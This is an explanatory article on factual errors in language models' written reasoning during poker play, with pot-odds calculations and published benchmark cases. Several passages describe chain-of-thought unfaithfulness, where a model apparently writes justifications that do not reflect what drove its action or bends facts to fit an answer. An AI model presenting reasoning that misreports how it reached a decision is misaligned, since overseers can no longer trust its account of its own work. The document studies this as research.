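# Factual errors in language-model reasoning that leave the action unchanged

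## What counts as a factual error that leaves the action unchanged

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out reasoning before they answer a question or choose an action. That reasoning can get facts wrong, even facts stated in the text the model has just received, such as a number, a playing card or whose turn it is. Sometimes the error makes the answer wrong. At other times the model does what it would have done anyway, or what an expert would have recommended, and the error has no visible effect. Such errors occur in mathematics, science and games. Poker is convenient for studying them because the game software records every card and chip, so anyone can check a model's statements against the record.

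Suppose a model playing two-player poker has 198 chips left and holds a seven and a two of different suits, about the weakest starting hand. The opponent raises to 20 chips. The model writes, "I have 98 chips left and seven-two offsuit, which is too weak to play against a raise," and folds. The chip count is wrong by 100, but folding is right with either 98 or 198 chips.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a real case close to this one in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the two of clubs and the ten of hearts in a game where both players had started with 100 chips and the pot held 6. The model wrote that it had 50 chips, but with only 6 in the pot, neither player could have had fewer than 94. It also called the hand a "suited connector", which means two cards of neighbouring rank and the same suit, and then raised. The mistake about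 the cards probably mattered more than the one about the chips, since the model cited the strength of its hand as a reason to raise.

### What a reader sees of the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer or action. Readers may see this text, a summary of it, or a short explanation that the model submits with the action. "Displayed reasoning" here means whatever text the reader is shown.

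Poker studies mostly collect short explanations. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had models play against a very strong poker program and asked for one or two sentences with each action. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), a tournament among seven models, asked for two or three. Five of those models also had a separate budget for longer reasoning, so they produced another text that may have been far longer than the explanation. The explanation can omit an error from the longer reasoning or introduce a new one.

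One of the errors that Provost and colleagues logged may be of the latter kind. GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, wrote that "Q9s" was a clear hand to continue with, and called. In poker shorthand, Q9s means a queen and a nine of the same suit. But the benchmark writes each card as a rank and a suit letter, so this hand appears as Qd9s, which becomes "Q9s" if the "d" is dropped. All five suit errors printed in the paper have a spade as the second card, so some of them could be slips of notation in the explanation, made by a model that had the right cards throughout. Such slips cannot explain all five, because the same model wrote that the ace of hearts and the six of spades had "strong suited playability", though the cards are of different suits.

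The prompt also affects what reasoning a model writes down. In pilot runs for *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a platform where models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, models often gave no strategic justification unless the prompt demanded one. An explanation written on demand may or may not describe what led to the action. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how well written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

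### The poker needed for the examples

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. The dealer then reveals up to five shared cards, called the board, in three stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. Players have a round of betting before the flop and after each stage. A player wins by making the best five-card hand from the seven cards available, or by being the only one who has not folded. The pot is the chips already wagered, and a player's stack is the chips that player still has. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so that there is something to play for.

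Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a full hand as the models see it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 start with 200 chips each and post blinds of 1 and 2. GPT-5 mini raises to 6 and Sonnet calls (matches the bet), making the pot 12. On the flop, Sonnet checks (passes without betting), GPT-5 mini bets 4 and Sonnet calls, making the pot 20. Both check the turn. On the river, Sonnet bets 10, GPT-5 mini calls with a pair of tens, and Sonnet wins the 40-chip pot with queens and fours.

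At that last decision, GPT-5 mini had 190 chips, faced a pot of 30 and needed 10 to call. The hand history gives only the last of these numbers, and the model has to calculate the other two from the starting stacks and bets. The prompt in *Poker Arena* gives the current stack, the pot, the amount to call and how often a call must win to break even, so a wrong pot size there is a copying error rather than an arithmetic error.

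Position means a player's place in the betting order. In a two-player game, the small blind acts first before the flop and last afterwards, and acting last is an advantage because the opponent has already moved. The legal actions are to fold, check, call, bet or raise, depending on what has happened so far. "No-limit" means a player can bet their whole stack, so a mistake about the stack's size can matter.

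### Which mistakes are factual

From here on, a misstatement is a claim in the reasoning that contradicts the recorded game state or the given problem. The game state covers the cards, the pot, the stacks, the seats and the bets so far. A claim about any of these is true or false regardless of whether the model's strategy is good.

When a prompt contradicts itself, the checker has to know which record counts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) prints a prompt for a simplified three-player poker game in which everyone starts with 100,000 chips. The player next to act has put in 15,000 in the first round and 50,000 in the second, which leaves 35,000, but the prompt gives that player's stack as 70,000. A model that wrote "35,000" would agree with the betting history and contradict the stated stack, and it would be harsh to mark that as an error.

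A model can also make a wrong estimate, for example of a hand's equity, which is the share of the pot the hand would win on average if all the remaining cards came out. Equity depends on which cards the opponent might hold. Dai and colleagues describe a hand in which GPT-4o judged a king and a ten of different suits too weak to continue with, although an equity calculator put its equity at about 60 percent. GPT-4o read the cards correctly but undervalued them. Calling this a factual error is defensible, but no entry in the game log contradicts it. Dai and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for a language model that grades other models' reasoning, and it counts both kinds of error in one score from 0 to 2. Misstated pot sizes and positions lower that score, and so do misstated equities and misjudged ranges of hands. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model misread the table or misjudged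 its chances.

A model can also start from correct facts and draw a wrong conclusion. In Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, an article in the statistician Nate Silver's newsletter, OpenAI's o3 model narrated a hand that ended with two queens, two fours and a five on the board. One player's pair of nines made queens and nines. Two others had only the board's queens and fours with an ace. The model split the pot between the two weaker hands. It had dealt the cards itself and listed them correctly, but it compared the hands wrongly. When asked separately which hand wins on that board, o3 answered correctly. A program can check for such wrong inferences as easily as it can check a chip count, because the rules fix the ranking of hands, but correcting a fact in the model's text would not repair them.

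Sentences about what might happen or what an opponent might hold can look like factual errors without being errors. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that chains of thought often explicitly consider possible futures. For example, "If a heart comes on the river" makes no claim about the current board. A checker can mistake such possibilities for errors. In *Poker Arena*, Singla and colleagues use a factual score that penalises reasoning for mentioning cards that are neither in the player's hand nor on the board. The model Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts with three hearts on the board, wrote that it had a queen-high flush, and worried about an opponent with the ace or king of hearts. Singla and colleagues counted the ace and king as hallucinated, although Kimi had mentioned them only as cards the opponent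 might hold. The paper also says that Kimi had only a flush draw, but two hearts in the hand and three on the board make five, so it did have a flush.

The last errors to exclude are those the model corrects. If a chain of thought contains "I have 98 chips, no, 198" and continues with 198, the model corrected the false figure before it acted. Anyone counting errors needs the full text, because a summary that kept only "I have 98 chips" would make the error look uncorrected.

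### Three meanings of "unchanged"

An error can be said to leave the action unchanged when the model takes the recommended action. This reference action is usually the choice of a solver, a program that computes a strategy close to unbeatable. An action that equals it is a matching action, regardless of the reasoning. Dai and colleagues used such a comparison in training, where one part of the reward was 1 if the model's final action agreed with the solver's and −1 if it did not. The test is easy to run because it needs only the log and the solver. The result can be ambiguous, though, because a good strategy often mixes actions, such as sometimes calling and sometimes folding with the same hand. Provost and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing an action that the ideal strategy never takes, which loses chips, from choosing one that it does take but with the wrong frequency. Under a lenient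 rule, any action that the solver sometimes takes would match.

Under the second meaning, the action is unchanged if the same model would also have taken it with the misstatement corrected. A log of a single decision can't establish this, because it doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. Testing it requires running the model on the corrected situation, preferably many times, since models choose their words partly at random and may act differently on two runs of an identical prompt. Without such reruns, the evidence is only indirect, though it is fairly good for the queen-nine hand. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, when it faced a raise from the small blind, re-raised only its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so it would probably have called if it had got the suits right.

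In the third sense, the error is unused, meaning that no later conclusion in the reasoning relies on it. The 98 chips in the constructed fold are an example, because the stated reason for folding is the weak cards. In a real example from Silver Bulletin, o3 wrote after a hand that the player with the nines had lost $650, although by its own account she had put in $1,150. The hand was over, so the figure could not affect any decision in it. Studies of mathematics also distinguish neglected errors, which are wrong steps that an answer relies on even though the answer is correct.

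An error can fit one of the first two meanings without fitting the other. In another constructed case, the opponent bets 30 chips on the river and the solver folds. The model misreads the bet as 90, writes that this is too expensive, and folds. When told that the bet is 30, it calls. The model's original fold matched the solver's, but the misreading caused it, and correcting the fact would have made the play worse. The table gives two other possible outcomes for the same spot.

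| Model's action, bet misread as 90 | Model's action, bet read as 30 | Solver's action | Matches the reference? | Unchanged by the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Call | Fold | Yes | No |
| Fold | Fold | Fold | Yes | Yes |
| Call | Call | Fold | No | Yes |

A researcher who looks only at the log and the solver cannot tell the first row from the second, which is the main reason to be cautious about any claim that a model "got it right anyway".

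Whether an error fits the third meaning also doesn't determine whether it fits the second. A model might write "I have only 98 chips, so I fold" when it would have folded just as readily with 198. An error that the model never mentions again can still have influenced the choice, if the written reasoning is not faithful. The same caution applies to errors that look harmful. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* reports that the poker player Victoria Livschitz reviewed the online tournament PokerBattle.ai and found models that misstated their hand, the board or the bet sizes and then justified aggressive actions with those mistakes. The models' written reasoning clearly used the errors, but we can't tell from the text alone whether they would have played less aggressively with the facts right.

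### How finely to describe the action

Whether an action has changed also depends on what counts as the same action. Suppose a model has 198 chips but believes it has 98. It holds the best possible hand on the river and decides to bet everything. If the log records only the type of action, it contains "bet" with or without the error, so the action counts as unchanged. If the log includes the amount, the action has changed, because the model bets 98 instead of 198. If the model can answer "all-in", the software bets the correct 198 chips despite the error.

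Studies record actions differently. The action list in *Poker Arena* attaches an amount to every bet and raise and has a separate entry for "all-in", so the same action can be recorded in two ways. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 400 chips answered "raise" with an amount of 400, when "all-in" would have moved the same chips. Qwen2.5-3B misjudged its stack in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. In that variant, "raise" fully describes the action, and an error about the stack cannot change the amount.

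Other games allow only certain bet sizes. The simplified game in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* allows bets of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 or 50,000 chips, up to the player's stack. A player with 35,000 chips who mistakes the stack for 30,000 still has the same bets to choose from, but one who mistakes it for 70,000 would wrongly count the 50,000 bet as available.

Amounts deserve attention because models often get them wrong even when they choose the right type of action. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives a model written strategic guidance during play, reports a recurring error in which the model is right to bet but picks a poor size, such as the full pot with a medium-strength hand when half the pot would have earned more. Comparing only action types would count such a bet as a match.

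Finally, the logged action may not be one the model chose. In *Game Arena*, the prompt does not list the legal poker actions. A model that attempts an illegal action gets one more try. If that is also illegal, the software checks on the model's behalf, or folds if there is a bet to call. A model that overestimates its stack and twice tries to bet chips it does not have could therefore be recorded as checking or folding. Because that action may match the solver's, a count of matching actions should exclude these substitutions.

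## When a misread number can change a poker decision

A misstated pot, stack or seat changes a good player's action only if the false value would make a different play best, and often it wouldn't. For the simplest decision, whether to call a bet or fold, a short calculation shows which errors matter.

### The calling threshold

Let P be the pot, including the bet the opponent has just made, and let c be the cost of calling. If the call ends the betting, a player whose hand has equity e wins P with probability e and loses c with probability 1 − e. The average gain from calling is therefore eP − (1 − e)c, which equals e(P + c) − c. Folding gains and loses nothing from this point on, so calling is better when e is above c/(P + c), a threshold called the pot odds.

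With a pot of 150 and a call of 50, the equity threshold for calling is 50/200, or 25 percent. A model that misreads the pot as 300 gets 50/350, or 14.3 percent. Under either threshold, it calls with 40 percent equity and folds with 10 percent. With 20 percent it should fold, but the misreading makes it call. A misread pot changes the choice only if the hand's equity lies between the true threshold and the misread one.

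By the same formula, calling with 20 percent equity loses 10 chips on average. The average loss grows as equity falls below 25 percent, but it never exceeds about 21 chips, because the model folds below 14.3 percent even when it misreads the number.

People make both harmful and harmless slips of this sort. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Basic Strategy*, a lecture from a 2015 poker course, contains one of each. In one example, a player with a 25 percent chance of winning faces a $60 bet into a pot of $100. The slide puts the price of the call at $30 instead of $60, which gives an average gain of $17.50. At the right price, the call loses an average of $5. In the other example, a player needs one more heart for a flush, with two cards to come. The lecture counts 49 unseen cards, but the player has seen two private cards and three on the board, which leaves 47. The slip lowers the calculated chance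 of a flush from 35 to 34 percent and the largest bet worth calling from about $442 to $404. The opponent has bet $370, so calling is right with either number.

A misread bet is more complicated than a misread pot because the bet counts towards both P and c. If the pot held 100 before a bet of 50, the threshold is 25 percent. If the model reads the bet as 500, the threshold becomes 500/1,100, or about 45 percent. The threshold stays below 50 percent however large the misread bet is, so a hand with more than 50 percent equity is still a call if the equity estimate doesn't change. The estimate may change, though, because a large bet suggests that the opponent holds different cards. *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) analyses a simplified game in which a hand's strength is a number between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the caller folds every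 hand below a cutoff that varies continuously with the size of the bet. In that game, misreading the bet changes the decision only for hands between the cutoff for the actual bet and the cutoff for the misread one.

Raising adds another threshold. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play hold'em and compared their actions with a fixed rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than five percentage points above them, and call in between. With a pot of 150 and a call of 50, the rule is to call with 25 to 30 percent equity and raise with more. If the pot is misread as 300, the calling range becomes 14.3 to 19.3 percent, so a player with 28 percent equity would raise instead of calling. Adding the raise threshold widens the range of equities in which the error changes the action from about 11 points to about 16. The rule is only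 approximate, as Wang acknowledges, because whether a raise is good depends on more than equity.

The formula also leaves out later betting. It is exact for a call on the river or a call of an all-in bet in a two-player hand, but earlier in a hand a player can win or lose more than the current pot. In an example from the MIT lecture, a player has an 18 percent chance of completing a flush on the next card and faces a $180 bet into a pot of $300. The threshold is 27 percent, so by the formula the player should fold. But the call breaks even if the player can expect to win another $340 after making the flush, because the $660 pot after the call plus $340 is $1,000, and $180 is 18 percent of that. The extra $340 has to come from the opponent's stack, so if the opponent has only $200 left, the call loses money on average. A model that misreads the $200 as $2,000 may call by mistake.

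### Misread stacks and seats

Stack sizes can also have thresholds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Pre-flop Analysis*, from the same course, works through a problem posed by the poker writer David Sklansky. The blinds are $1 and $2. The player in the small blind holds an ace and an eight of different suits and must either fold or go all-in with the cards face up, against an opponent with more money. Going all-in is profitable with a stack below about $62. A player who misreads a $40 stack as $140 therefore gives up a profitable play, while one who misreads a $198 stack as $98 folds either way.

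In a two-player hand, neither player can lose more than the smaller stack. If a model with 500 chips faces an opponent with 100 and misreads its own stack as 300 or 5,000, the most it can lose is still 100.

The effect of a stack error can also depend on the cards in ways that are hard to guess. In *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) computed the best strategy for a player who only goes all-in or folds, in a tournament with blinds of 300 and 600 and 8,000 chips in play. With 1,800 chips, the small blind should go all-in with a jack and a two of different suits and fold a four and a three of the same suit. With 3,600 chips, it should do the reverse, so a model that misread 1,800 chips as 3,600 would play both hands wrongly. Miltersen and Sørensen explain that an opponent facing the smaller stack calls with many poor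 hands, against which the jack does well. Against the larger stack, the opponent calls with better hands, which more often contain a jack and a higher second card.

Very short stacks make some other mistakes harmless. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, studied a similar all-in-or-fold game and repeatedly removed every action that does worse than the alternative whatever the opponent does, until no such actions remained. This determined the right play for 167 of the small blind's 169 distinct starting hands when both players had three big blinds, 124 when they had five, and 85 when they had eight. For those hands, a false claim about how often the opponent calls doesn't change the right play, as long as the opponent also avoids such inferior actions.

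Seats matter before the flop because a player who acts early has more opponents left to act. Singla and colleagues use reference rates for how often a good player enters the pot at a six-player table: 22 percent of hands from the first seat to act, 27 and 33 percent from the next two, and 45 percent from the button, which acts last after the flop. Suppose that any hand worth playing from an early seat is also worth playing from every later one. A model that misreads the first seat as the button then enters with 23 percent of all hands, which it should fold, and correctly chooses between entering and folding with the other 77 percent. Mixing up the two middle seats changes that choice for only 6 percent of hands. These figures are rough because the rates do not separate calls from raises.

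Under a cautious rule in the MIT lecture on pre-flop play, a player calling an all-in bet needs 50 percent equity plus five points for each other player still to act. With 63 percent equity, the player should call if two others are left to act and fold if three are, so miscounting them by one can change the decision. With a strong enough hand, neither the seat nor the stack matters much. The lecture recommends going all-in from any seat with a pair of fives or better, or with an ace and at least a ten, if nobody has bet and the stack covers no more than ten rounds of blinds and antes. On the river of a two-player hand, a call ends the betting from either seat, so a misread seat does not change the calling threshold.

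### Errors per statement, decision or hand

The measured rate of misstatements depends on whether a researcher counts them per statement, per decision or per hand. Suppose a model makes three checkable statements per decision, about the pot, its stack and its seat, and each is wrong 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.98³, or 94.1 percent, so about 5.9 percent of decisions contain at least one error. *Poker Arena* logged 9,115 actions in 1,000 hands, or about nine per hand across all players. If every player made errors at this rate, about 42 percent of nine-decision hands would contain at least one misstatement.

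Errors are often not independent. A model that misreads the blinds may get both the pot and its stack wrong. If each of these three errors occurs in 2 percent of decisions, the share of decisions with at least one ranges from 2 percent, if they always occur together, to 6 percent, if no two ever do. Longer reasoning is also more likely to contain an error. At the same 2 percent per statement, a chain of thought with 30 independent statements has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one. Counting the decisions that contain an error therefore makes a model that writes more look less accurate, even if each of its statements is just as reliable.

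Some published scores combine measures with different units. Singla and colleagues measure invented cards as a share of the explanations written after the flop, but correct pot odds as a share of calls and folds. A model that never mentions pot odds scores zero on the second measure, so its low score would partly reflect omissions and could not be converted into a number of false statements.

The frequency in question here, how often a decision contains a misstatement and the action stays the same, is a product of two factors:

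share of decisions with an error × share of those decisions in which the action survives the error.

If 5.9 percent of decisions contain an error and the action stays the same in 80 percent of those, then 4.7 percent of all decisions contain an error that doesn't change the action. A reader who sees only the 80 percent figure could form a very different impression of the model from one who sees only the 4.7 percent figure.

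The survival rate must be measured on decisions that contain errors. Wang found that 60.6 percent of 791 decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference rule. Multiplying 5.9 percent by that figure would be wrong, because misstatements may be more common in long, complicated hands, where the model also plays worse. The survival rate also depends on the size of the error. If equities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, misreading a pot of 150 as 300 would leave 89 percent of call-or-fold decisions unchanged, and misreading it as 160 would leave about 99 percent unchanged. Equities in real hands are not spread evenly, so neither figure is an estimate for actual play.

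### Five reasons an action can survive an error

An action can stay the same for at least five reasons. Researchers can test for them by editing the model's written reasoning and letting it continue, or by changing the game state in the prompt and letting it start over. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used the first method, inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed.

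**The model did not use the fact.** In the seven-two example, the model should still fold if the researcher corrects the misstated stack or changes the actual stack size within a wide range.

A model may use a misread number and still choose the same action if the error doesn't change whether calling is correct. Suppose the model has 40 percent equity, must pay 50 to call, and misreads a pot of 150 as 300. If the pot is corrected to 150, calling is still correct. Rewriting the pot as 60 raises the equity needed to call to about 45 percent, which should make the model fold.

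A model in *Poker Arena* can misstate the pot in its explanation and still use the correct threshold, which it gets from the prompt. Editing the pot in the explanation would then not change its action, but changing the figures in the prompt could. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes what may be a similar case, in which a model decoding a cipher writes the letters S, T, A, Z and then answers "STAY". The model may choose "STAY" because it is the more common word, and if so it would be wrong whenever the answer was "STAZ". A poker model might likewise choose the usual action for its cards.

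Two misread numbers can cancel out. Suppose the pot is 150 and a call costs 50, so a call needs 25 percent equity to break even. A model that misreads these as 300 and 100 gets the same threshold and still calls with 30 percent equity. If it corrects only the pot, the threshold rises to 40 percent and it folds a hand it should play. If it corrects both numbers, the threshold returns to 25 percent and it calls.

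The model may choose its action without relying on its written reasoning, and write a justification to fit. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models gave different release dates for the same film in two versions of a question, which let them give the same answer both times. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most models gave nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers to a question, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change. If the text has no influence on the action, editing it should not change the action, but changing the prompt still might.

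The table gives the predictions for a single misstated fact. "Across a threshold" means far enough to change the action of a player who relies on that fact.

| Reason the action stayed the same | Correct the value in the text | Move the value in the text across a threshold | Move the true value in the prompt across a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not used | Same action | Same action | Same action |
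| Used, but no threshold crossed | Same action | Action changes | Action changes |
| Right value used, wrong one written | Same action | Same action | Action changes |
| Two errors cancelled | Action can change | Action changes | Action can change |
| Text did not drive the action | Same action | Same action | Action can change |

Correcting the misstatement is therefore a weak test on its own, since four of the five explanations predict no change. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models in earlier experiments often kept their conclusions after researchers disrupted their reasoning. This does not by itself show that the text was irrelevant. A researcher can also edit other parts of the reasoning, such as the stated strength of the hand. The action should change if the model used the right value despite misstating it, but not if the text had no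 influence.

### Matches by chance

A poker player usually chooses among two to four types of action, so a model will sometimes match the reference by chance. The reference used by Singla and colleagues enters the pot with 22 percent of hands from the first seat. A model that always folded there would match it 78 percent of the time. A model that ignored its cards and entered with a random 22 percent of hands would match it 66 percent of the time, since 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.66. In general, the agreement expected by chance is the sum, over all actions, of the model's frequency for each action times the reference's frequency for the same action.

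A model's strong habit can also lower its agreement with a rule. In 97 percent of the cases where Haiku misapplied Wang's rule, the rule called for a raise and the model checked, called or folded. Whether or not it has its facts right, a model that seldom raises will often disagree with a rule that often calls for raises, and its folds will sometimes match the rule's.

To correct for this, a researcher can compare decisions that contain a misstatement with similar decisions by the same model that do not. The two groups should have the same betting round, seat and legal actions, and about the same gap between equity and threshold. If 80 percent of actions match with a misstatement and 82 percent match without one, the errors probably have little effect. If the figures are 80 and 95 percent, either the errors or whatever causes them has a large effect.

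Testing whether a correction changes the model's own action also requires reruns with nothing corrected. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the actions an equilibrium strategy mixes are worth the same, so a different action on a rerun need not mean that the correction mattered. Suppose a model repeats its action in 85 percent of unedited reruns and 83 percent of reruns with the misstatement corrected. The correction lowered the rate by only two points, even though the action changed in 17 percent of the corrected reruns.

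Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, met a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. An earlier measure was how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, with a high rate interpreted as a sign that the reasoning had little influence. Some small models, however, favoured a particular letter whatever the question. The researchers therefore measured how often each model picked the same letter after the options were randomly shuffled, and divided the original score by that rate. The high scores of the less capable models fell sharply. But the corrected score still rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74 percent of its variation, perhaps because a model that knows the answer gives it with or without written reasoning. A strong poker model may likewise choose the best action before and after a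 correction, so comparisons between models also need to account for how well each one plays.

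## Errors recorded when language models play poker

The most detailed set of misstatements from published poker matches comes from the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, in which Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that had beaten the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and both players started every hand with 20,000 chips. The prompt listed the cards, the pot, both stacks, both positions and the legal actions, so a model only had to copy these facts. The models had no calculator and returned each action with a short explanation.

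The best model, GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after a statistical adjustment for luck. Folding every hand lost about 65, and GPT-4, the oldest model tested, lost 136. Claude Opus 4.6 finished about 4 big blinds behind GPT-5.3, but the standard error of that difference is about 5, so the order at the top is uncertain. GPT-5.4 lost 18 big blinds with extra-high reasoning and 57 with none, so reasoning before acting clearly helps, and errors in it could plausibly do harm.

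### Misread suits and boards

Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 mistook unsuited cards for suited ones, or the reverse, in about 2 percent of its holdings. They saw the same mistake in every language model they tested. It arose mostly before the flop and persisted through the hand.

Two percent of 5,000 hands is about 100. The figure covers only errors about suits, and it depends on what the models mentioned, since an explanation that doesn't say whether the cards are suited can't contain this error. Provost and colleagues don't give a rate for errors about pots, stacks or positions.

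The paper's appendix gives nine examples, five of suit errors and four of other misread cards. The last column of the table shows the action that each explanation indicates.

| Model | Actual cards | What the model described | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | Queen of diamonds, nine of spades | Queen-nine suited | Call |
| GPT-5.3 | Ace of hearts, six of spades | Ace-six suited | Raise |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | King of hearts, jack of spades | King-jack suited | Raise |
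| Claude Opus 4.5 | King of hearts, nine of spades | King-nine suited | Check |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Queen of clubs, ten of spades | Queen-ten suited | Raise |
| GPT-4 | Eight of clubs, seven of spades | Eight-six suited | Call |
| GPT-4 | King of spades, four of hearts; three fives on the board | Five fives on the board | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nine of diamonds, seven of spades; one king on the board | Two kings on the board | Check |
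| Gemini 3 Pro | King and two of clubs; one queen on the board | The queen of spades twice on the board | Check |

The models would probably have taken most of these actions even if they had read the cards correctly. Their explanations overstate how much suits matter before the flop. If all five shared cards are dealt, two suited cards make a flush about 6.4 percent of the time and two unsuited cards about 1.9 percent, so mistaking unsuited cards for suited ones makes a flush seem 4.5 percentage points more likely than it is.

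All three raises came from the small blind, where many models raise with almost anything. In the *Game Arena* matches that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.5 raised 88 percent of its hands from that seat and GPT-5.2 raised 92 percent. A model that raises that often would almost certainly raise with an unsuited king-jack. The comparison is imperfect because the stacks in those matches were half as deep, the prompt was different, and GPT-5.3 may not play like GPT-5.2.

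GPT-5.3's explanation for calling with the queen and nine also contains a correct calculation. The small blind had raised to 225, so the model had to add 125 to a pot of 325 and needed 27.8 percent equity to break even. The model wrote "about 28%".

The king-nine hand had reached the river and the board held no more than two cards of any suit, so nobody could have a flush and it hardly mattered whether the king and nine were suited. But the explanation seems to contain a second error, which Provost and colleagues do not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 was in the big blind and wrote that the action had been "checked to me". By the usual rules, and in the sample hand in the benchmark's prompt, the big blind acts first after the flop, so nobody could have checked to it. (The appendix's summary of the rules reverses this order, apparently by mistake.) The model preferred checking as a safer way to "realize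 my showdown value", meaning to compare hands without risking more chips. Checking ensures this for the last player to act, but here the small blind could still have bet. Checking a middling pair may well have been right anyway, in which case the error about position left the action unchanged.

GPT-4's claim to have five fives is more worrying. A deck has only four, and the model actually held three fives with a king and a six, which loses to any hand with an ace, a five, a six, a two or a pair. GPT-4 wrote that the hand would probably be a draw unless the opponent folded, and a player who believes that sees no risk in calling a bet of any size.

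The last two examples are milder. Whether the board had one king or two, Claude Opus 4.5 had no pair and no good draw, so checking was reasonable. Gemini 3 Pro had nothing better than king-high on either version of its board. Both models also claimed a "gutshot", a straight draw that needs one particular rank, but neither had one at that point in the hand. A gutshot would, if anything, have been a reason to bet, but both models checked.

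### How much the suit errors could cost

Provost and colleagues write that errors of this kind "likely explain some, but not all" of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI. They do not report how often misreading a hand changed a model's action, or how many chips the models lost in such hands.

If 2 percent of hands contain a suit error, GPT-5.3 misreads two hands in every 100. Those errors would have to cost an average of 8 big blinds each to explain its entire loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands, or 4 each to explain half of it. The call with queen-nine cost 1.25 big blinds, so losses of 4 or 8 would have to come from later betting rounds.

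A misread card could change the action if the model doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose a model holds the ace of hearts and the six of spades but treats both as hearts, and the flop has exactly two hearts, which happens about one time in eight. The model would then count four hearts and a 35 percent chance of completing a flush. It actually has three, and needs hearts on both the turn and the river, which come about 4 percent of the time. That 31-point overestimate can easily turn a correct fold into a call for a large part of the stack.

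An error that changes the action may not lower a model's average winnings in this benchmark. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit a player who chooses sound actions with the wrong frequencies. If the ideal strategy sometimes calls and sometimes raises with an unsuited queen-nine, a model that misreads the cards as suited and raises for that reason loses nothing on average by raising.

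The benchmark's records could probably be used to test whether suit errors explain part of the gap. Judging by the standard error reported for GPT-5.3, an average over 100 hands is uncertain by about 0.2 big blinds per hand, assuming misread hands vary about as much as others. If a model lost half a big blind more on misread hands than on similar hands it read correctly, the difference should be visible. An effect of that size would explain only 1 of the 16 big blinds, so even a small contribution could be detected. Until someone makes this comparison, the claim is plausible but untested.

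### Misread hands in PokerBattle.ai

The evidence from PokerBattle.ai is less reassuring. Nine models played no-limit hold'em for five days, with blinds of $10 and $20. The match began on 27 October 2025, according to Card Player. Each model had a $100,000 bankroll, sat down with $2,000 at each of four tables and played about 3,800 hands. The organisers published the hands and the models' reasoning for every decision.

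OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. Together they won $99,128, nearly the $100,000 that Meta's Llama 4 lost. Van der Hoeven says the other models responded to Llama's loose play by trying to get into pots with it. A model could therefore do well by exploiting one poor opponent, even if its own reasoning contained errors. Victoria Livschitz, whose analysis van der Hoeven summarises, also considered the sample too small for firm conclusions about which model plays best.

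Livschitz found the better models competent before the flop, when o3, Claude and Grok chose sensible raise sizes for their positions. The misstatements that accompanied aggressive play were costly later in the hand, but they may not have caused the aggression, because these models were aggressive in general. When unsure, they tended to call or raise rather than fold, so some would probably have bet or raised even if they had stated the facts correctly.

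The bluffs are stronger evidence that errors changed the action. Livschitz found that models rarely bluffed on purpose, and that many apparent bluffs came from misread hands or wrong ideas about equity. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* also traces the models' bad bluffs to misread hands. When a model that almost never bets a weak hand deliberately bets one after describing it as strong, the error most likely changed the action, because the model would probably have checked or folded had it read the cards correctly. TechRadar also mentions models "forgetting their own 'position'", but gives no example.

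At least one expensive mistake in the match came from misjudging what the opponent might hold, rather than from misreading a card or chip count. In one large pot, Gemini 2.5 Pro committed 500 big blinds, or $10,000, with a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces. Van der Hoeven attributes the mistake to Gemini including too many bluffs among o3's possible hands, even though Gemini recognised that it was often behind.

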